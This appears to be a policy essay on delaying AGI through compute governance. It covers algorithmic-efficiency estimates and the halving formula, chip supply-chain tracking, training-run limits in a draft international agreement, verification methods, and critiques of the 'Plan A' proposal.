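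Some critics doubt that openness would discourage racing. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one pointed out that the inventor of a method would still get to use it first. That advantage might be small under Plan A, since rivals could watch the work from the start instead of waiting for a product. The same critic worried that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another noted that a government can loosen a secrecy rule later but can't take back what it has published.

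A more radical critic, commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement, wanted penalties for researchers who pass on new methods. The critic feared that someone would publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which is an extreme form of premise 4. Only people with security clearances could learn advanced methods, and Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories, and American officials in Chinese ones. The proposal was meant to slow AI drastically, and the critic argued that stopping researchers from sharing their discoveries would slow the whole field because AI has advanced mostly through such sharing.

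Defenders of Plan A replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They also questioned whether a secret shared by two governments would be stable. If each government hid its research from the other, neither would know what the other had found, and both would have reason to race. If they inspected each other's laboratories but told nobody else, both would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could use it in a project hidden from the other. The critic agreed that this would be very bad, estimating a 95% chance of human extinction within three years even then, but still preferred it to everyone having the algorithm. The critic mainly wanted the restrictions to delay the algorithm's discovery.

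The point about hidden defection is a weaker argument for openness than it first appears, because publication would give the same two governments the same algorithm, along with everyone else, and they could hide its use just as easily. But since governments could defect secretly, restricting publication can't replace checks on what each does with its chips. The strongest argument for openness is that outsiders could help decide which research is safe enough to continue. This matters only if some research does continue, since outsiders would have much less to examine under a complete halt.

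The two sides also want different things from regulation. Plan A is meant to delay AGI while deliberately increasing the number of capable builders, so that no company or country gains too much power. Under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that governments would adopt the whole plan. They might ban open-weight models, which concentrates power, and never require companies to publish their algorithms. Penalties for sharing methods would be meant to bring a longer delay and fewer builders, but they would have to contain the ideas that spread most easily. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how likely a published method is to make a small stock of chips dangerous.

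## How better algorithms reduce the compute needed

Premise 4 is that as knowledge spreads, building a dangerous model takes less compute, so a limit on chips restrains fewer and fewer people. How soon a limit would fail depends mostly on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates of this rate range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

### The halving formula

Suppose the training compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months. If the capability needs C₀ today, then after t months it needs

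C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

and the wait for a reduction from C₀ to C is t = h × log₂(C₀/C).

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the halving time h at about 8 months, using hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability would fall 100-fold, from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^24, after 6.64 halvings, or about 53 months. A developer who now needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days would then need 290 for the same 100 days.

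The newest general estimate puts the rate much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, guesses that the compute needed falls about 10-fold a year. That makes h about 3.6 months, and the same 100-fold reduction takes 24 months. Ho is very unsure and gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold a year. The reduction would take more than six and a half years at the lower rate and 14 months at the higher one.

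The formula also gives an estimate of how long a limit on hardware might last. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, about 1/1,800 of the 29,000 needed to do the job in 100 days. If the compute needed keeps falling at the 2024 rate, 16 would be enough after about seven years. If it falls 10-fold a year, they would be enough after a little over three.

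These calculations assume that h stays constant, but h depends on how much research people do. Under Cotra's formula, cutting both research labor and experimental compute to a tenth would make h ten times as long, so the seven years would become about seventy and the three years would become more than thirty. A research ban could therefore keep a chip limit effective for much longer, even if many people evaded the ban.

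AI that speeds up research would shorten h instead. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much AI would have to speed up research for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In their model, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% in the period since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

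The formula also needs a starting value, which is the compute required for the first AGI, and nobody knows it. If the first AGI takes 10^28 FLOP, a small group has to wait for a 10,000-fold reduction before it can build one with 10^24 FLOP.

### Estimates of the rate

Researchers estimate how fast the compute needed falls in two main ways. One is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and time, as Ho and colleagues did. Such models can assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given moment, which Ho now calls clearly false. The other is to choose a score, list the AI models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. This requires fewer assumptions but often leaves only a handful of points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute.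 Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a 240-million-fold improvement in a year.

Scher used the second method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of twelve score levels. The compute needed fell 16-fold each year at the median level, while a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold. A critic thought the method unreliable because the estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact figures and gave 20-fold as his overall guess, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic forecast a reduction of about 13-fold for the following year, which was not far from Scher's guess.

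*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied both approaches to scores from many benchmarks. Its main estimate was that the compute needed falls 6-fold a year, and its alternative estimates were 10-fold and 20-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction | Time for a 100-fold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 53 months |
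| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, main method | 6-fold | 31 months |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 24 months |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 20 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | About 60-fold | About 14 months |

The slower figures are still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly 2–6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of up to 10-fold but use 3-fold in their own calculation.

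Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best capability anyone can reach. Catch-up is probably faster, since followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of models that have reached it. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

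Regulators should therefore be careful about applying Scher's rates to AGI. The rates are a good guide to how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities falls. But if governments halted frontier development, followers would have no stronger model to learn from, and Ho points out that distillation alone doesn't produce new capabilities. A small group trying to build the first AGI would have to advance at the slower frontier rate, without the large experiments that frontier developers run today.

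### Training a model and running it

The price of running a finished model is also falling, and people often confuse it with the compute needed for training. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips, price competition and better algorithms all contribute to that. After excluding the effects of chips and competition, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that algorithms made models only about 3 times cheaper to run each year.

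If a capable model takes less compute to run, someone who already has it can run many more copies, which matters if the copies do AI research. This doesn't let anyone train a better model, but a model that reasons for longer on each problem can match one that took more compute to train. A limit that counts only training compute would miss that gain in capability.

### More builders and stronger leaders

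Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of better algorithms. More people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and those with the most compute can develop more advanced capabilities than before (the performance effect).

Suppose a small group can train with 10^24 FLOP and a leading company with 10^27, while methods improve 10-fold a year. Two years later, the group can build what takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the company can build what would take 10^29. The group has gained a lot but is still a factor of 1,000 behind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows frontier training compute growing 5-fold a year, so in reality the company would probably pull further ahead.

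The access effect threatens any regime that tries to keep the number of builders small. It also threatens permanent prevention, because the necessary hardware may eventually become too small for inspectors to find. Chips are also improving, and according to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys has grown about 49% each year since 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends that monitoring either cover far more chips than currently necessary from the start or expand over time.

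The performance effect, in which better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute, could undermine attempts to delay AGI by capping compute. If a law limits every company to 10^26 FLOP per training run and methods improve 10-fold a year, then after two years the companies can build models that would have taken 10^28 FLOP when the law passed. To keep capability constant, the government would have to lower the limit 10-fold every year or slow the research that improves the methods.

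The performance effect also helps regulators, because if the companies with the most compute reach a dangerous capability first, governments have some time to prepare before others do. For a 1,000-fold gap in compute, they would have three years if the compute needed fell 10-fold a year, or almost seven at the 2024 rate. They would lose that time if someone stole the model, or if the leading companies had stopped development and a hidden project reached the capability first.

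### Discoveries made on a few chips

Limits on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett estimated how many chips the 36 methods in his catalog had required. He looked up the original paper for each method, added up the compute used to train every model in its experiments, and recorded the capacity of the hardware. When a paper left out these details, he sometimes got them from its authors.

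The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP by this count. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak rate would do that in under four hours. Nine of the 36 methods took negligible computing because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the results. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across chips, needed the capacity of about 50 H100s.

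A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out about half of the methods, and Barnett thinks even this figure overstates the limit's effect, because researchers could have run their chips for longer or designed experiments that used less compute. He adds that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this work.

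But Barnett counted methods without measuring how much each one helped, so half the methods could account for nearly all of the progress or very little of it. ZeRO, for instance, is of little use to someone with only eight chips.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much individual methods contribute. They define the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C) of compute C. If the old algorithm needs C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). Most earlier work treated f as a constant, which implies that a student and Google would get the same gain.

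They began by changing one feature of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes gave less than a 2-fold gain. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They added other researchers' estimates for improvements outside their own tests, which brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

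To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models, at several sizes of up to 29 million parameters. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023:

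| Source of gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute better between larger models and more training data | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade. So people with little compute have benefited much less from better algorithms than the leading companies have.

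This weakens the access effect and casts doubt on using past rates in the halving formula. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2017 and then discovered nothing else, but kept training larger models. Their models would have looked more efficient every year compared with LSTMs of the same performance, but a developer who already used transformers would have gained nothing. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves 63% a year measured against LSTMs and not at all measured against ordinary transformers. If much of the past improvement was of this kind, the compute needed for today's capabilities could fall much more slowly than 3-fold a year.

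The extrapolation is the weakest part of this work. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and projected the results across about five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test data improvements or anything developed after 2023. Ho and colleagues had considered whether returns to scale improve over time and found the effect negligible in their data. Ho now takes the idea seriously but thinks better data also explains much of the progress.

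Scale dependence can't easily explain Scher's results either. The models he compared came out years after the switch to transformers, and small ones kept matching the scores of much larger ones. Distillation, better data and training in reasoning probably explain most of that. Small builders can use all three, although distillation depends on someone else's stronger model.

Barnett doubts that a limit on compute would by itself slow algorithmic progress much, while Gundlach and colleagues think it could slow progress substantially, partly because some methods look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. The transformer fits both accounts. Its inventors needed only one machine, so a strict limit would not have prevented the discovery, but it would have kept everyone from most of the benefit for as long as the limit held.

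### A much more efficient kind of AI

Scale dependence would give little protection if someone discovered a different kind of algorithm that worked well on very few chips. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, expects this to happen, probably within 5 to 25 years (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025).

Byrnes starts from the belief, which he doesn't defend, that large language models will never reach superintelligence. He argues that the human brain shows some other algorithm can do what they can't. In his view, most of human intelligence comes from the cortex, a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million similar units. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence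 has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

He guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an algorithm to human level from scratch. Existing scaling trends don't persuade him otherwise, because different algorithms have different trends, as LSTMs and transformers do. He also expects that once the new approach had produced anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years to turn it into superintelligence. That work could take two years or almost no time.

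If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world could train a superintelligence once the algorithm was known. Chip controls would then not prevent superintelligence or keep the number of builders small, and they would hardly delay it. Delaying it would require slowing the discovery of the algorithm, but Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results.

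Byrnes argued in 2025 that such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered, because a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, had long stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes also didn't expect language models to find the algorithm before people do, because he thought they would remain research tools comparable to a search engine.

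A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that several newer designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match transformers without clearly beating them, and took this to mean that most gains come from scale, whatever the design. Another commenter replied that these designs may all share a limitation of the general approach, which a brain-like algorithm would avoid. The designs' similar performance is evidence against an easy improvement on transformers, but weaker evidence about a system that learns in a completely different way.

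According to a further comment, a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computing in a lifetime, an amount that cost about $200,000 in 2025. The commenter saw this as a reason to expect a breakthrough, since many more people can now afford experiments on that scale. But one gaming card couldn't do that much computing in a practical amount of time. Even an H100, at 40% of its peak rate, would need about 24 years, and finishing in two weeks would take more than 600 of them. The 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would need about a year and a half. If the new algorithm needed as much compute as a human lifetime, chip controls would slow small groups considerably but wouldn't stop a group willing to wait that long.

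Another reply used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. From how its strength grew with compute, the commenter estimated that surpassing a skilled human takes about 30 to 300 times as much compute as matching one. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within days. It is a weaker argument that chip control would work, because even 300 gaming cards are much easier to hide than a frontier data center.

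Byrnes has used the findings of Gundlach and colleagues to support his case. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have increased training efficiency less than 10-fold. He checked this estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. If so, researchers got most of the transformer's benefits soon after they discovered it, and they might do the same with the next big idea.

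This split is a guess, and Byrnes calls it fairly weak evidence. The transformer is also an imperfect precedent for his scenario, which requires a jump whose main benefits are available on a few chips. It was a rare jump of the kind he expects, but its advantage grew with compute, which favored companies with large data centers.

Byrnes's view would gain support if language models stopped improving well short of running a company by themselves, or if a small system learned difficult skills without imitating human text and with far less compute than a language model needs. The opposing view would gain support if language models came to do such work and the most valuable new methods kept helping mainly at large scale. So far, language models have done more than Byrnes expected. METR's tentative finding that AI accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of model improvement at Anthropic is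 hard to reconcile with his comparison of language models to a search engine. That counts against his claim about language models, but an algorithm that needs far less compute could still exist, and language models might help someone discover it.

No such algorithm has appeared yet, but that is little reassurance to regulators. Byrnes expects one to look unimpressive until two years before superintelligence at the earliest, and perhaps until the training run that produces superintelligence.

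## Controlling chips instead of people

For now, building a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. The main reply to the argument that too many people can contribute is that regulators can therefore watch the few places with enough chips, rather than everyone with the necessary knowledge. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the best targets for verification, partly because developers will probably need more of it as AI systems gain wider abilities.

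### Who makes AI chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues described the supply chain in late 2025:

| Step | Suppliers |
| --- | --- |
| Designing the chips | Nvidia designs the vast majority |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90% of the market and probably makes most AI chips in two or three plants |
| Building extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker |
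| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Two or three companies dominate |

Inspectors at these plants could record every new AI chip and track it to the data center that installs it. They could easily tell AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Taiwan's disputed status complicates any treaty, but its nuclear inspections offer a model. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

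China is building its own chip supply chain. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported in May that Huawei's AI chips were entering mass production and that China's most capable AI lab was launching frontier models on Chinese chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that weak manufacturing equipment still limits China to weaker chips and keeps it dependent on foreign cloud computing. It also found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment, so this disadvantage may not last.

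A second supply chain could still be tracked, since Chinese chip plants are also large industrial sites, but foreign inspectors can enter them only if China agrees. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, calls control of new chips easy because so few companies can design them. That is reasonable if the US and China both want the controls to work. If only one of them does, it can restrict its chip sales to the other but can't count the chips the other makes.

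### Limits on training runs

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed chip rules. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers could do smaller runs without approval. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP.

To get approval, a developer would have to submit its code and training data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The international authority could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

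These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more compute than the proposed ban would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low threshold partly because better algorithms could make models more capable with the same compute.

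A training limit is hard to enforce if inspectors don't know where the chips are. The draft would therefore require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

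The choice of 16 comes from a calculation of how long an illegal run would take on hardware below the limit. If a run needs F operations, and n chips each perform r operations a second at full speed but achieve only a share u of that, the time is

t = F / (n × r × u)

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which lets an H100 perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and that they run at half that speed. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Under the more cautious assumption that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the two runs would take 18 days and about five years.

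So the owner of an unmonitored cluster could cross the approval threshold in days or weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. A patient group could wait two years, and Scher and colleagues say the authority might have to lower the limit, for example to eight H100-equivalents. They didn't start lower because smaller clusters are harder to find. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so hardly any hobbyist would break the rule by accident.

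### Finding the chips that already exist

New chips will soon outnumber the ones that exist today, which might seem to make the old ones unimportant. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever share of the world's total they make up. They expect the search to go very differently for large and small clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find | Planned registration |
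| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging | Year 2 |

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Supplying that much power takes large transmission lines, which satellites can see. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. To find clusters that small, officials would have to rely on sales records, buyback programs and informants.

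The planned dates for 1,000 and 100 chips fall just before clusters of those sizes could finish a banned run, so the schedule would be tight even if everything went well. The schedule also conflicts with the draft agreement's 120-day deadline for countries, since registering the smallest clusters would take until the second year.

A government that wanted to cheat could start diverting chips before signing a deal. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. That implies a world stock of more than 100 million when the deal begins. A project with 1.5 million could finish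 a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two days.

If that estimate is roughly right, counting chips can't permanently prevent a major power from training a dangerous model in secret. It could still keep the secret effort far behind, because the rest of the world would have at least 70 times as much compute, and perhaps 1,000 times. The project's members rely on this gap, which is partly why they would let the supply of lawful chips grow.

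### How Plan A's rules differ

Both plans would track chips from the factory and put nearly all of them in inspected data centers, but for different purposes.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades | Delay superintelligence to 2040 while research continues |
| Training | Fixed limits, with a ban above 10^24 FLOP | A temporary worldwide pause, then training under joint rules with the research made public |
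| Chip production | The authority may cap yearly output | Output keeps growing |
| Buying chips | The authority tracks all sales and approves transfers | Buyers register, accept inspections and need permission to resell |
| Shutting chips down | Operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify | Either government can eventually halt the chips remotely |

In Plan A, each government could also destroy much of the other's computing power. *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary of the plan, quotes a passage in which China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each side's chips are within the other's reach. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose those chips. The plan calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction."

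A critical response to *AI 2040* argues that this threat would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but no comparable signal would show that an AI project had become dangerous, and experts would probably disagree about whether it had. A government might also destroy the chips for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending on them less. A member of the *AI 2040* project replied that the plan would still be better than no agreement, and invited critics to propose better rules for settling disputes.

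The growing stock of chips is another risk. If the deal broke down and the chips survived, their owners could quickly use them for forbidden research. The proposal by Scher and colleagues has a smaller version of this problem, because it would also let existing chips keep running. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Keeping the chips shortens that warning time, which they accept because the chips are so useful for ordinary AI services.

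One commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement proposed a variant that would heavily restrict the chip supply without trying to stop algorithmic progress. They guessed this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That is much longer than the halving formula suggests for a fixed limit, so the guess depends on scarce chips also slowing the search for better algorithms.

### Checking what the chips are doing

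Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out whether their owners are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The methods differ greatly in how close they are to use:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | That declared chips stay in place | Usable now, if inspectors get access |
| Power, heat and network measurements | Where large sites are and how busy they are | Usable for finding sites, but weak evidence of training |
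| Slow data links between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one model together | Needs fairly small changes to existing equipment |
| Rerunning declared work | That the operator really did what it declared | Designs and early research |
| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is and what it is running | Probably years away in a form that would withstand a government |

Slowing the data links hinders training a model much more than running it, because training moves far more data. When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange changes to its parameters. For a trillion-parameter model, one full set of changes is about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, whereas a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second could carry more than a million words of text a second, but would take 28 hours to send the terabyte. *Mechanisms to Verify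 International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a slow one to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code or private conversations. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train with much less communication between chips.

The operator keeps records of the work its chips did, and inspectors rerun a random sample of that work on other computers to see whether the results match. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors can therefore run their checks on relatively few chips.

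They also have to show that the operator left nothing out. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of the total. To prove that its chips did no such run, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6% of the chip-hours, including those when chips were idle. If the ban started at 10^26 FLOP, accounting for 61% would be enough. A low threshold gives more protection against better algorithms but makes verification much harder.

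Rerunning the work also exposes secrets, since whoever does it can see the model and the users' requests. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using a data center that both governments trust not to leak, but calls this "a tall order." *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that needs no chip trusted by both sides. Devices on the network cables would record traffic, and inspectors would evaluate it on computers with no outside connection. Guards and inspections would protect the equipment, so its security wouldn't depend on seals or secret keys alone.

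On-chip mechanisms could make most visits unnecessary. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms. They still expected that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a government's attempts to defeat them.

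Several researchers think the remaining work is manageable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concluded that, with the right preparation, checking AI chips would be about as hard as problems that arms inspectors had handled before. That preparation includes starting with an incomplete inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, judged that even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify compliance with rules for AI data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

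That effort has barely begun. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government coordinate building a fully verifiable data center, which suggests that nobody has built one. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, called on hardware engineers to build verification devices and test whether they work.

A government could still enforce a halt without these tools. Under the draft agreement, an operator must switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off. If the technology is immature, the world would therefore lose services that it could otherwise keep. Military and intelligence data centers are harder to handle under such an agreement. The draft allows less intrusive checks there, although a rival would be most likely to suspect a secret project at these sites.

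### Whether this requires a surveillance state

Many critics of Plan A called its chip rules Orwellian. Alexander answered them in July 2026 on Astral Codex Ten by comparing the rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must record each sale in a database that doctors can see. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients, but they haven't turned the country into a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

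Alexander guessed that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. A chip expert he consulted said 20th to 95th. Ordinary buyers would notice little, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and cheaper devices don't contain such a chip. Under Plan A, taxing or redesigning consumer chips would be considered only if their production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level. Alexander expects that to happen in the mid-2030s without an AI-driven economic boom.

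Controlling chips is a good answer to the fear that inspectors would search people's homes. The critical response to *AI 2040* raises a more serious problem with what inspectors could see inside the data centers. Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly all the computing that runs AI models, and to readable copies of what users send. If most businesses, campaigns and private citizens come to rely on AI, this access would expose much of their thinking to the state.

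The plan provides for services that keep no record of conversations. But according to the critic, it caps the computing power for fully private services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run services with a weaker privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion would run services with none. At those limits, about one chip in a million would be used for fully private services. The critic adds that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else, since the deal has no penalty for doing so.

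A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, where fewer companies would control frontier AI and the public would know less about how they used it. The member added that the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share, which suggests that the loss of privacy is partly a choice. To enforce a rule that only separates training from running models, officials can rely on slow cables and chip counts and don't have to read anyone's conversations. They would have to read some if they also wanted to control what people use the models for.

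### Training spread over many sites

Inspectors look for large clusters, so a developer who could train across many small sites might escape notice. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that, as of July 2026, the largest successful decentralized run was about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run and used specialized AI chips in different places. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and Alexander thinks even the Chinese government couldn't arrange that in secret.

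The 0.1% figure matters more for the draft agreement, whose limits are far below the frontier. If a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 0.1% of it is 5 × 10^23, which is half the level at which the proposed ban would apply and 50 times the level at which developers would need approval. Decentralized training therefore does little at present to undermine a rule aimed at the largest models, but it could already matter for a rule as strict as the one Scher and colleagues want. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring might have to reach sites with as few as 5,000 chips, and says that tracking the chips themselves is more reliable than searching for hidden data centers.

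### Running existing models

A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and inspectors can look for that pattern. Running a finished model leaves no such pattern, since someone can do it on a few chips for an hour. A request for help with AI research differs from a request for help with tax software only in its content, which inspectors can't see from outside the data center. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether monitoring how models are used would remain reliable as models improved.

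Chip rules also give some control over where models run. The draft caps both the memory and the speed of unmonitored clusters at those of 16 H100s. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs the memory of about 35 H100s, so it would need a declared facility. Many smaller open-weight models would fit under the limit. For closed models, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the parameters inside a few very secure data centers and closely monitoring how people use the models there.

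Plan A would begin by pausing training while letting companies keep running their existing models. This would stop new models from appearing, but existing models that can do AI research could keep finding better algorithms. In the scenario, the governments respond by requiring that publicly released models be bad at AI research, but inspectors can't check compliance with that rule by counting chips.

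## What chip export controls and compute thresholds have shown

No government has tried chip rules as strict as those in Plan A or the draft agreement, but several have tried milder ones. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold. Neither measure was meant to stop AGI development, but the export controls show how well a government can keep chips from determined buyers, and the thresholds show whether regulators can identify the developers of the largest models.

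### Four years of changing rules

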